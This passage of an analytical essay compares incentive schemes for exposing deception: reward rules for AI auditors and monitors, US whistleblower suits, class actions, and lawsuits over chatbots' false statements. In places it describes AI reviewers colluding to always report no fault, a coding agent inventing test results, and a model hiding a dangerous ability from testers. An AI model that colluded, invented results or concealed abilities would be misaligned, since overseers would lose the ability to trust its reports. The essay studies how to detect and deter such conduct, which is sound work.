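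However, two reviewers who always report no fault earn 7/9 each, while two honest reviewers average 2/3. If the reviewers agreed to do this, either could earn more by breaking the agreement, but two copies of the same model might not break it. The designer also has to know what each reviewer expects the other to see. Bergemann and colleagues discuss experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), who used an expert model to supply these expectations. Training with the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when it was trained to deceive.

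### Competition and the monitor's own bias

Rewards can also make agents compete when neither is trustworthy. Suppose two agents estimate how long a job will take, and the true answer is ten hours. One would like to say twelve and the other eight. The designer knows that their biases are equal and opposite, but not their size. Bergemann and colleagues tie both rewards to the difference between the estimates, so that the difference reveals the biases and the rewards offset them. With one choice of rewards, the agents say 10.2 and 9.8, and other choices bring them as close to ten as the designer likes.

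This fails if both agents are biased toward exaggerating, as two models with the same training might be. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to set the rewards when the designer doesn't know how the biases are related.

They also ask how much power to give a weak monitor that can see a stronger agent's bias but has a bias of its own. Suppose the right action lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the monitor prefers actions 0.1 too high, and the agent sometimes prefers actions 0.3 too high. If the agent is biased less than about 9% of the time, the developer does best by letting the monitor only approve or reject the agent's work. If the agent is biased more than about 12% of the time, the developer does best by letting the monitor set the agent's rewards. A more powerful monitor corrects the agent better but also imposes its own bias, which is a reason not to let the auditor act as the judge.

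### How to pay the detector

In both the solver-auditor experiments and the auditing simulations, a detector paid mainly for catches could stop looking. Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards as behaviour changes, which requires a supply of problems with known answers. Bova and colleagues keep paying auditors who find nothing, but the government must then find out what those auditors missed. Bergemann and colleagues fix the reward rules in advance, which requires the designer to know a lot about what the agents believe or how their biases are related.

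Fixed rules are the riskiest choice if the agents keep learning. The economist Lynne Kiesling makes a similar criticism in *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* (2026), contrasting fixed rules with electricity markets in which prices change every few minutes. When too many devices draw power, the price rises until some of them use less. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and leave rules that change over time to future work.

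A developer can both adjust the rewards and pay for vigilance. The default table failed partly because the auditor lost nothing by ignoring a faulty program, and some of the controller's other tables penalised this. For an AI auditor, a developer can combine a large reward for proven catches with a penalty for missing lies that random review exposes. These training rewards use up no budget, although the audits and the judge's reviews still cost money. An outside auditing firm has to cover its costs in the years when it catches nobody, so it needs a regular fee, and somebody has to check whether its work is worth paying for.

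## Do rewarded whistleblowers find fraud that officials miss?

A whistleblower who sues under the US False Claims Act gets only a share of what the government recovers, while an auditor gets a regular fee. Congress first offered these rewards in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the government during the Civil War, and increased them in 1986. Private people have since brought thousands of suits.

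### How a suit works

Suppose a contractor bills a federal agency $2 million for software tests it never ran, and one of its engineers finds that the test logs are empty. The engineer can become a relator by hiring a lawyer and suing the contractor on the government's behalf. At first the contractor doesn't know about the suit. Willett (2026) explained for a federal appeals court in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the complaint stays under seal for 60 days, or longer for good cause, while the government investigates.

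The government then decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the relator has a secondary role. If it declines, the relator can continue alone, but the government can still join later if it has a good reason. The government can also ask the court to end the suit, even if the relator objects.

To win, the relator must show that the contractor more likely than not knowingly made a false claim, so an honest mistake isn't enough. The contractor then owes up to three times the loss, here $6 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator gets 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government took over the case and 25% to 30% if it didn't, so the engineer's share of the $6 million would be between $900,000 and $1.8 million.

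Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, describes when a suit is worth bringing. A relator and lawyer who are indifferent to risk will sue if

*π* × *s* × *R* > *C*,

where *π* is the chance of winning, *s* the relator's share, *R* the recovery and *C* their costs, including the harm to the relator's career. With a 40% chance of winning and a 20% share of $6 million, the engineer and the lawyer can expect $480,000 between them.

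If the contractor had billed only $50,000 for missing tests so far, the whistleblower could expect $12,000 and probably wouldn't sue, even if the contractor was going to bill another $50,000 every month for years. The reward depends on past losses, but much of a suit's benefit to the public comes from preventing later fraud. Leder-Luis suggests also paying whistleblowers a share of those later savings.

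### What the 2025 figures count

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits and the government opened 401 investigations, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Of the record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments that year, more than $5.3 billion came from whistleblower suits, many of them filed in earlier years.

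This doesn't mean that whistleblowers found three times as many frauds as officials did. Many suits fail, and officials who investigate whistleblowers' complaints have less time to open their own cases.

Suits that the government declined to join would be better evidence, since whistleblowers won them without its lawyers. The total for these suits was $2.29 billion, according to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. But the coalition, which campaigns for whistleblower suits, notes that much of this comes from judgments that are on appeal and haven't returned any money. Two of them, against the drug company Janssen and the pharmacy benefit manager CVS Caremark, make up more than four-fifths of the total.

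The Janssen judgment is the largest in the act's history. A jury found the company responsible for nearly 160,000 false claims by unlawfully promoting two HIV drugs, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The triple damages came to $360 million, which implies a loss of $120 million. Penalties of about $8,000 per claim added $1.28 billion, so the company would pay nearly 14 times the loss.

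It is unclear whether officials had missed anything in this case. In August 2025 the Justice Department told the appeals court that the trial judge had made several errors, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*.

The whistleblowers received only about $330 million in 2025, or 6% of the recoveries from their suits. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) that appeals and disputes over shares may have delayed some payments. Some settlements may also have covered claims far beyond what the whistleblower had alleged.

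Even the amounts companies have paid are a poor measure of deterrence. Suppose fraud falls from $10 billion to $2 billion a year because people fear whistleblowers, while the share the government recovers rises from 10% to 20%. Recoveries then fall from $1 billion to $400 million, although the law is working much better.

Recoveries also don't show how much fraud remains hidden. TAF Coalition calculates that whistleblower suits recovered 0.076% of federal spending in 2025, but nobody knows what share of that spending was fraudulent. Leder-Luis cites an official estimate that 8% of 2017 payments in traditional Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, were "improper". That figure includes honest claims with missing paperwork but not fraud backed by convincing documents.

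### Who reveals corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who exposes fraud in large companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, and narrowed these to 216 alleged frauds by removing smaller companies, dismissed cases, settlements under $3 million and some other kinds of case. They read about 800 news articles on each one to find out who first exposed it. For Enron, they credit a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower.

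In 152 of the cases, the company's management didn't reveal the fraud. Employees revealed 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors revealed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, revealed 7%. But regulators of particular industries revealed another 13%, so officials as a whole exposed slightly more of these frauds than employees did.

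To test whether money motivates whistleblowers, Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. The government pays for much of US health care, so an employee who discovers fraud in that industry can often sue for a reward. Employees revealed 41% of the health care frauds and 14% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how heavily regulated each industry was and how many layers of management its companies had. But the percentages imply that employees revealed only about nine of the 22 health care frauds, so a few more or fewer cases would change the result considerably.

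Employees also had the advantage of seeing evidence at work. Across all the groups that might expose a fraud, inside information raised a group's chance of exposing it by 15 percentage points, while a financial incentive raised it by 23. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger penalties, the effect of inside information disappeared. They think outsiders are willing to investigate more when the stakes are high.

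More than a third of the employees who reported fraud hid their identity. Of those who didn't, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 promised to protect employees who report fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had led more of them to come forward, at least in the two years their sample covers.

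Rewards can make up for a lost career, but usually don't. In the three suits in the sample that had already settled, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but these were exceptional cases involving very large companies. In Leder-Luis's much larger sample of health care suits, the median reward was $250,000.

The study includes only frauds that somebody exposed. Rewards might double the number of employees who come forward and still leave most fraud hidden.

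### What happened to Medicare spending

Leder-Luis measured what happened after whistleblower suits rather than how much they recovered. He grouped the suits by the kind of fraud alleged and studied four groups that each had more than $100 million in settlements. Together, these groups accounted for $1.9 billion, about 7% of the total from health care suits.

One group of cases concerned extra payments that Medicare makes to hospitals for unusually expensive patients. Hospitals could increase these payments by manipulating their cost reports. When a whistleblower sued the hospital company Tenet in November 2002, Medicare was spending about $500 million a month on the extra payments. After the litigation, that spending fell by more than half across all hospitals. Tenet settled for $788 million without admitting guilt.

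Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits by looking for other kinds of spending, or other hospitals, where payments had risen in a similar way. Few had risen at the same time, so he shifted their records in time until the rises lined up. He then combined them into a weighted average that matched the disputed spending as closely as possible before the first suit. The estimated saving is the difference between that average and the disputed spending after the first suit.

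Over five years, the savings came to $18.9 billion, after subtracting any increase in spending on substitute treatments. That is about ten times the settlements, although the ratio varied widely between the four groups. The government spent less than $108.5 million on all False Claims Act litigation in 2018. The $18.9 billion excludes any savings from other types of fraud that people gave up because they feared a suit.

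But the four groups are among the largest successes, so they don't show what a typical suit achieves. Some of the savings may also have other causes. The payment formula for expensive patients, which hospitals exploited, applied only until 2004, and a new formula would have cut these payments even if nobody feared a lawsuit. Another group concerned Botox, which its maker had allegedly promoted for unapproved uses such as headaches. Regulators later approved it for migraines, so some of the spending that was cut may have been worthwhile. Leder-Luis also reports the results without Botox.

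It is harder to say whether officials would have caught these frauds anyway. Medicare could see in its own records that the extra payments were rising, but it relied on the hospitals for the cost figures behind them. An employee who knew how a hospital prepared those figures could explain the rise. Leder-Luis compares spending with and without particular suits, and doesn't estimate what would happen if the government spent more on investigators instead of rewarding whistleblowers. He cites earlier research in which states that stepped up investigations of Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, also reduced fraudulent treatment.

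Rewards may also deter fraud before anyone sues. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, Heemin Lee compared companies that faced whistleblower suits under state laws with other companies and concluded that such laws can help deter it.

### Suits that recover nothing

Only 35.7% of the 3,269 health care suits in Leder-Luis's data recovered any money. Successful suits levelled off at about 75 a year after 1995 while the total kept growing, so most of the additional suits failed. This doesn't prove that they were baseless, because relators drop some good cases that cost too much to pursue. Nervous companies also settle some bad cases, so a recovery doesn't prove fraud.

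Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards encourage frivolous suits, because the share of suits that were dismissed or settled for small sums was lower in health care than elsewhere. But they counted shareholder suits, which offer no whistleblower reward. Leder-Luis's more relevant figures show that the government has to examine about three accusations for each one that recovers money.

AI may increase the number of weak suits. Nearly all of the growth in 2025 came from suits outside health care and defence, of which whistleblowers filed 798. TAF Coalition says the Justice Department appears to believe that "data miners" are driving this growth by using AI to search public records for signs of fraud. Morgan Lewis suggests another cause, the department's public call for whistleblowers on subjects such as tariffs, cybersecurity and diversity programmes. The firm expects some of the resulting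 suits to come from partisan groups that care more about changing how institutions behave than about rewards.

Leder-Luis's inequality implies that cheaper searches could bring the government many more hopeless complaints. Suppose a suit would recover $1 million and the relator would keep 25%. If preparing the suit costs $100,000, it is worth bringing only when the chance of winning is above 40%. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, a chance above 0.8% is enough. The government would still spend about as much examining each complaint.

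The government's power to end whistleblower suits offers some protection against those it considers meritless or harmful. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and told regulators that the sites were breaking the rules. Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued, and the government declined to take over the case. It later intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026.

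The government had bought the vaccine and its own regulators had authorised it, so the government was judging an accusation that could have embarrassed it. An AI company that judges accusations against its own model has a similar conflict of interest.

### The challenge to private suits

Some judges think that only the government should be able to bring these cases. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had misrepresented patients' conditions to Medicare. The government declined to take over the case. In 2024 a trial court in Florida ruled that relators are "officers" of the United States, and that the Constitution's Appointments Clause doesn't allow people to become officers by filing a suit.

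The Eleventh Circuit overturned that ruling on September 1, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. The court held that an officer has a continuing position, while a relator's role lasts for one case, earns at most one payment and can't pass to anyone else. But it sent two other arguments back to the trial court, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit’s Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open*. One is that the president has too little control over relators, and the other is that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to enforce federal law in this way.

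Every other federal appeals court that has considered such challenges has rejected them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The question could still reach the Supreme Court. Three justices have said or suggested that the Court should consider the issue, but it declined a petition to do so in May 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co*. Janssen has raised the same arguments in appealing the $1.6 billion judgment against it, but that appeal has gone to mediation.

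The November ruling in Jackson's case may help relators on one of the open questions. If the government can end a private suit even after declining to join it, it is harder to argue that the president has no control over the suit. If the Supreme Court sides with the challengers anyway, the government could still bring its own cases, but it would lose the private suits that now make up most of the docket.

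### Who is the insider for an AI system?

The engineer with the empty test logs is useful because the contractor didn't choose what the engineer saw. The closest equivalent at an AI company is an employee, who may know that a model failed an honesty test, or that it invents test results for customers, long before anyone outside could prove it.

Some employees who report dishonest AI systems could already earn a reward. If a company charged a federal agency for a coding agent's verified work while knowing that the agent often invented its test results, an employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act. The act wouldn't help if the customer were a private business, or if nobody at the company knew the results were invented. An employee could also tell the SEC about a company that misled investors about its models. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, but unlike someone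 suing under the False Claims Act, the employee can't continue the case if officials decline to pursue it. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that the SEC's programme received more than 52,000 tips and rewarded 214 people in its first ten years.

Laws written for AI have focused on protecting whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who reported that a coding agent makes up test results would rarely meet that standard. Senator Charles Grassley, who led the 1986 changes to the False Claims Act, introduced a federal AI Whistleblower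 Protection Act in May 2025 that proposed remedies for employees who suffer retaliation. Neither measure offered whistleblowers a share of any penalty, and experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that protection alone may not persuade many people to speak up.

Becker and Stigler wanted to prevent bribery by letting enforcers keep the whole fine, but a whistleblower who gets only a share of the penalty can still be bribed. Suppose an employee has a 40% chance of winning a suit that would cost the company $30 million. The company expects to lose $12 million, while an employee with a 20% share expects to gain $2.4 million, so both would be better off if the company paid, say, $5 million for silence. If five employees know, the company would have to pay each of them at least $2.4 million, and the total of $12 million is as much as it expects to lose from the suit.

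Another AI model could also act as an insider. A monitoring model can read every session log, including those no employee has time to read, and doesn't risk a career by reporting what it finds. But the company decides which logs the monitor reads and who sees its reports, and can retrain it if it raises too many alarms. Jackson could sue after Ventavia fired her and continue after the government declined to join the case. A monitoring model would have a similar way to bypass the company only if its reports also went to someone outside it, such as the customer or a regulator, who could act without the company's consent.

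The data miners show that outsiders with AI can also search for fraud, but they depend on records the government publishes. AI companies rarely publish session logs, so an outsider with the same tools would have far less to search.

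## Do class actions and private lawsuits deter deception?

Customers can read the answers they get from an AI company's system, even though outsiders can't read its session logs. A customer who loses money because of a false answer can sue even if the government lost nothing and no one inside the company has disclosed anything. Most such losses are too small to justify an individual lawsuit, so class actions exist to let customers sue together.

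### Thirty dollars, a million times over

The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* gives the example of a company that costs a million consumers $30 each. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $30, so the company could keep the $30 million. If one consumer can sue on behalf of all, the case becomes worth a lawyer's time, because the lawyer takes a fee out of the award.

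The result of the case binds the other consumers, who usually play no part in it, so a judge has to certify the class first. That usually takes more than 40 members whose claims involve the same questions. A judge would probably certify a class of customers who were all promised the same nonexistent refund by a chatbot, but might not certify one whose members each received a different invented test result from a coding agent, because each of them would have to prove that a different report was false and show what they lost because of it.

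Each member has $30 at stake and the lawyer may have millions, so their interests can diverge. Suppose the company would pay up to $15 million to settle, with $12 million going to the class and $3 million to the lawyer. Instead, it offers $4 million for the class and $5 million for the lawyer. The company saves $6 million and the lawyer gains $2 million, while the class loses $8 million. A judge has to approve the deal, but both parties in court want it approved.

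A company facing a large class can also settle a weak claim out of fear. If a suit has a 2% chance of ending in a $3 billion judgment, the average loss is $60 million, but a company that the judgment would bankrupt might pay $100 million to avoid the risk. Judges do dismiss some weak claims early, such as a Californian's suit against the maker of Cap'n Crunch for implying that its "Crunchberries" were fruit.

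Most class actions settle well before trial, often before a judge has certified the class, according to *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission. Courts therefore seldom rule on whether the disputed statement was false.

### Too many suits and too few

Even with an honest lawyer, the number of suits may be wrong. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, points out that people who sue ignore the costs they impose on the defendant and the courts. They also ignore the benefit to strangers if the threat of a suit makes companies more careful. His two examples concern accidents:

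- An accident costs the victim $10,000 and nobody can prevent it. The victim spends $3,000 to sue and the company spends $2,000 on its defence, but the suits prevent no accidents.
- An accident costs the victim $1,000, and the company could cut its probability from 10% to 1% by spending $10. Nobody pays $3,000 to recover $1,000, so the company spends nothing and accidents cost $100 on average. If victims always sued, the company would take care and the average cost would fall to $70, including legal costs.

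In general, let *h* be the harm, *x* the cost of taking care, *q* the probability of harm if nobody sues and *q*′ the lower probability if victims do. A victim sues when their own legal costs are less than *h*. But suits benefit society only when

*q*′ × (everyone's legal costs) < (*q* − *q*′) × *h* − *x*.

In the second example, the left side is $50 and the right side is $80, so society would gain $30 from suits that no victim would bring.

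Class actions can correct this shortage. If 100 victims share the $3,000 cost, each pays $30 to recover $1,000. But class actions also make it cheaper to sue over harm that nobody could have prevented, and no developer can build a model that is always right. Shavell expects fewer wasteful suits when victims must prove negligence, which supports judging AI systems by a standard like the "negligent falsehoods" of Evans and colleagues.

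He also doubts that product liability suits add much deterrence, because a company whose products hurt people loses customers anyway. That assumes customers find out about the danger. They often find out that a ladder is unsafe, but not that a chatbot misreported a medical study. When they don't find out, neither reputation nor lawsuits give the company much reason to be careful.

### What companies did when suits became harder

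To find out whether lawsuits deter lying, researchers look for a change in the law that affected some companies and not others. Comparing companies that face many suits with companies that face few can't answer the question, because lying itself attracts suits.

One came on July 2, 1999, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, interpreted a 1995 law more strictly than other courts did. The law had made it harder to start a securities class action, in which shareholders sue over misleading statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Tightens Standard in Investors’ Fraud Suits* (1999) reported that shareholders now needed facts that pointed to deliberate recklessness, rather than just recklessness, before they could demand the company's internal documents.

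Securities class actions then fell 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than elsewhere, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, found that restatements, in which companies correct their past accounts, increased among companies in the Ninth Circuit relative to others. The increase was concentrated among companies most likely to face well-founded suits, so the threat of a suit had probably been deterring real misreporting.

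An early draft, *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* (Hopkins, 2012), also examined revenue whose timing companies can partly control. Among large western companies in industries that attract many suits, this revenue rose by an average of 3.7% of the quarter's total. But these companies had been recording unusually little of it before the ruling, and afterwards they matched companies elsewhere. Some of the increase may therefore have come from companies giving up excessive caution. The restatements are better evidence of deception, since a company restates only when its accounts broke the rules.

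*Does Litigation Risk Affect Meeting-or-Beating Earnings Expectations?* (2025) found that Western companies also became more likely to meet or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts. They did so by adjusting accounting estimates, and investors rewarded them less than before for meeting or beating forecasts.

The ruling also affected what companies disclosed voluntarily. In a study described by the American Accounting Association, Joel Houston and three colleagues matched 467 western companies with similar ones elsewhere. Before the ruling, both groups issued about the same number of earnings forecasts. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. When a Supreme Court decision made the standard more uniform in 2007, the western companies began issuing more forecasts again, which makes a coincidence less likely.

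Suits can also make reports harder to read. *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that after the ruling, the western companies' reports became easier to read relative to other companies' reports, partly because they included fewer warnings about risks. Companies that feared suits had apparently been adding warnings to protect themselves.

### Where the studies disagree

A second group of studies uses "universal demand" laws, which many US states adopted at different times. Under these laws, a shareholder who wants to sue a company's directors or executives on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, must first ask the board to bring the case.

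*Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?* (Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma, 2025) found that after these laws passed, executives and other insiders made more profitable trades and sold more shares just before bad news, which suggests that suits had been deterring them. But *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies issued more earnings forecasts after the laws, whereas Houston and colleagues found that they issued fewer when suits became harder to bring.

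The laws may not have made suits rarer. Toynbee (2021), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, describes research with three colleagues that found no significant drop in derivative suits after states adopted the laws, based on suits between 1996 and 2015. Such suits were rare before and after, and a shareholder could still go to court if the board refused. Some of the changes that other researchers had attributed to the laws began before the laws passed. More than twenty papers had used this method, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

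The Ninth Circuit ruling did reduce the number of suits, but it came during the internet boom, when many western technology companies had other reasons to exaggerate. Appeals courts in three other regions also ruled on accounting cases that year. Huang's *Securities Law Precedents, Legal Liability, and Financial Reporting Quality* avoids depending on one ruling. It covers 321 appeals court decisions between 1999 and 2021 and scores how friendly each region's courts had become to companies. Where courts were friendlier, shareholders were less likely to sue companies that had misreported. Those companies also spent less on internal controls, paid their auditors less and managed their earnings more aggressively.

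An earlier version, *Securities Law Precedents, Litigation Risk, and Misreporting* (Franke, Huang and Li, 2021), used a somewhat different set of rulings but gives an idea of the size of the effect. About 9.8% of the companies' annual accounts contained misreporting, and three more dismissals in a region raised that share by about 2.2 percentage points. The result held when the researchers left out the years around the 1999 ruling.

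The effect of friendlier courts appeared only where it was hard to tell whether managers had meant to deceive, not where the fraud was obvious. Most falsehoods by AI systems would be similarly ambiguous, since an outsider can rarely prove what a model believed or what its developer knew. How much lawsuits deter AI companies may therefore depend heavily on whether courts require proof of intent.

All of these studies count only the misreporting that somebody found, which *The Impact of Litigation Risk on the Commission and Detection* (2026) calls a "partial observability problem". If fewer lies were discovered because there were fewer suits, misreporting rose more after 1999 than the studies measured. Still, the evidence that shareholder suits deter some deception is fairly good, and better than the evidence that they compensate people.

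### How much reaches the victims

For its 2019 report, the FTC obtained records of 149 consumer settlements from the firms that administer them. In many settlements, people have to file a claim to get any money. Carlton Fields' *Take Notice* reports that the median share who did so was 9%, and that the average was 4% when larger cases counted for more. JD Supra reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found almost the same rates in its own study, with a median of 8% and a weighted average of 4%. The FTC warns that its sample may not represent all consumer class actions.

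Some people may not have realised they could claim money. When the FTC showed volunteers emails about settlements, fewer than half understood that the email was about a settlement or refund and wasn't an advertisement. Larger payments weren't associated with more claims.

People tend to cash the cheques they receive, so the advocacy group Public Citizen recommends paying them automatically wherever possible. An AI company could often do this, because it has its customers' account details and may have a record of what its system told each one.

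Deterrence depends on how much the company pays, not on who receives it. A company that must pay $30 million loses the same amount whether 4% of the victims share it or all of them do. But if the settlement lets the company keep whatever nobody claims, a 4% claims rate reduces its bill to $1.2 million plus legal fees.

### Suits over what AI systems said

Shareholders filed 207 securities class actions in 2025, and AI-related cases grew faster than other categories, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Securities suits concern companies' statements to investors, not their models' output to users. The early suits over false statements by AI systems mostly had a single plaintiff. They included one each over an airline's chatbot, ChatGPT, Meta's AI assistant and the AI summaries in Google's search results.

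| Case | False statement | Who noticed | Time from discovery or statement to result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A customer could claim a bereavement discount after travelling | The customer, when the airline refused to pay | 15 months | C$812 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A radio host had faced a lawsuit for embezzlement | The journalist who had asked ChatGPT, within hours | Two years | OpenAI won |
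| *Starbuck v. Meta* | An activist had joined the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | The activist, from a post on social media | One year | Private settlement |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | A state attorney general was suing a solar company | Customers, who cancelled their contracts | No trial by November 2025 | The company sought over $100 million |

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline web page it linked to. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation in February 2024. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and could use a tribunal that handles small claims without lawyers. Other customers who had received the same answer would have had to bring their own cases.

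In the ChatGPT case, the journalist had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit that didn't involve the radio host, Mark Walters. The journalist checked the answer and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the false statement about Walters, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had lost nothing. A developer training a model, by contrast, can penalise a false statement whether or not anybody believed it.

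The solar company's case is closer to what defamation law was made for, because the company says that customers believed the statement and left. It learned of the problem only when some of them explained why they were leaving. Other people may have read the same summary and never called the company.

### Does the penalty reach the model?

A company that loses a suit can respond in several ways, and retraining its model may be the most expensive. After the activist Robby Starbuck complained about a false claim, Meta stopped its assistant from discussing him in text, but a voice feature later repeated the claim. A Meta executive apologised in April 2025 and admitted that the company's fix hadn't addressed the underlying problem. In the settlement that August, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI, which at least gave him some influence over how the company develops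 its models.

In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. By late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would break off any answer when it was about to write his name. This stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim about Hood but left the model just as likely to falsely accuse other people of crimes. It also made ChatGPT useless for legitimate questions about anyone named Brian Hood.

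Whether retraining an assistant saves a company money depends on how many victims collect compensation. Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 false statements a year that cost users $300 each, or $30 million in total. One in 1,000 leads to a payment, averaging $5,000, so the company pays $500,000 a year. Better training would cost $2 million a year and halve the false statements. It would spare users $15 million but save the company only $250,000 in payments, so a company that considered only its own costs wouldn't do it.

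A class action that recovered the whole $30 million each year would change that, because better training would then save the company $15 million. But if only 4% of victims filed claims and the company kept the rest, it would pay $1.2 million, and better training would save it $600,000. Leaving out legal fees, paying the claims would still cost the company less than better training.

The company pays and the model doesn't, which is similar to how securities settlements already work. In his 2012 draft, Hopkins notes that directors and executives personally paid only about 0.4% of securities settlements on average, with companies and insurers paying most of the rest. Gary Winnick, the founder of the telecommunications company Global Crossing, paid an unusually large $55 million, but he had sold more than $730 million of stock before the company collapsed. Yet companies seem to misreport less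 when suits are easier to bring.

The spending on internal controls and auditors may explain how lawsuits deter deception. A company that expects to pay for its executives' false statements has a reason to hire people to catch those statements first. An AI company that expected to pay for its model's false statements would likewise have a reason to buy better graders and run more honesty tests. Lawsuits would then work mainly by leading developers to spend more on evaluators. A judgment could also affect models that nobody had sued over, because developers would change how they train later models.

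Lawsuits will probably deter deception less in AI than in accounting, for two reasons. First, executives can read about a ruling and change what they report, as they seem to have done after the 1999 ruling, but a model's behaviour changes only if someone works out what caused the falsehood and alters the training, and the developer doesn't learn the cause from a settlement. Second, a case ends one or two years after the statement, and by then the company has probably replaced the model that made it.

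The company may also protect itself without making the model more honest. It could attach a warning to every answer, since warnings helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters. The risk warnings that Fu and colleagues studied made financial reports harder to read, and a chatbot that hedges every sentence would be harder to use too. If a plaintiff has to prove that the company knew about a falsehood or deliberately ignored it, the company has a reason not to run honesty tests, because the results could become evidence. A negligence standard would weaken that reason, since failing to test could be negligent.

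### Harm that nobody can sue over

Some users have given up the right to join a class action because companies often include a clause in their terms that sends disputes to private arbitration, one customer at a time. A customer who has lost $30 is unlikely to go through arbitration alone. When Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its search engine had confused him with a convicted terrorist, a court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024.

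Other false statements do harm that is hard to prove in court or too small to sue over. If a chatbot praises a user's weak business plan, the user may lose a year's savings but would struggle to prove that the praise was insincere or that it caused the loss. Someone who wasted an afternoon on a fabricated reference has lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Thousands of such users could not bring a class action either, because each was given a different reference and their claims have too little in common.

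Lawsuits also work poorly against lies told inside an AI company. If a model conceals a dangerous ability from the developers who test it, no customer has yet relied on its false answers, so nobody outside the company has a loss to sue over. If the company then releases the model and the ability causes a disaster, the victims can sue, but their losses may exceed everything the company owns.

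## Does an opponent help a weaker judge find the truth?

A company could use AI debate to question a model it hasn't released, because debate doesn't require a customer to have suffered a loss. But debate works only if hearing an opponent helps the judge reach better verdicts. Researchers have tested this on law students, members of the public and AI models, with mixed results.

### Attorneys who had to pay for facts

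In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) gave 104 first-year law students a case about a man who had stabbed a friend in a fight. The question was whether he had acted in self-defence. Each student played an attorney, bought facts from the experimenters and chose which ones to pass on to a judge. Each new fact cost more than the last, much as real evidence gets harder to find. Half of the students each represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half had instructions to help the judge reach a fair decision, and the verdict didn't affect their pay.

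The partisan attorneys searched harder than the neutral ones only when most of the facts were against them. When a quarter of the facts favoured their side, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral attorneys. When half or more of the facts were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while neutral attorneys passed on roughly the same mix of facts they had found.

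This can make a weak case look stronger than it is. Among partisans who faced another partisan, those with the weaker side bought 27.5 facts on average and those with the stronger side bought 17. If each had passed on only the facts that helped their own side, the judge would have received about seven facts for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger. The weaker side would then have had 35% of the evidence in court, even though only 25% of the available evidence favored it. A debater defending a lie usually has the weaker side, so it could benefit in the same way.

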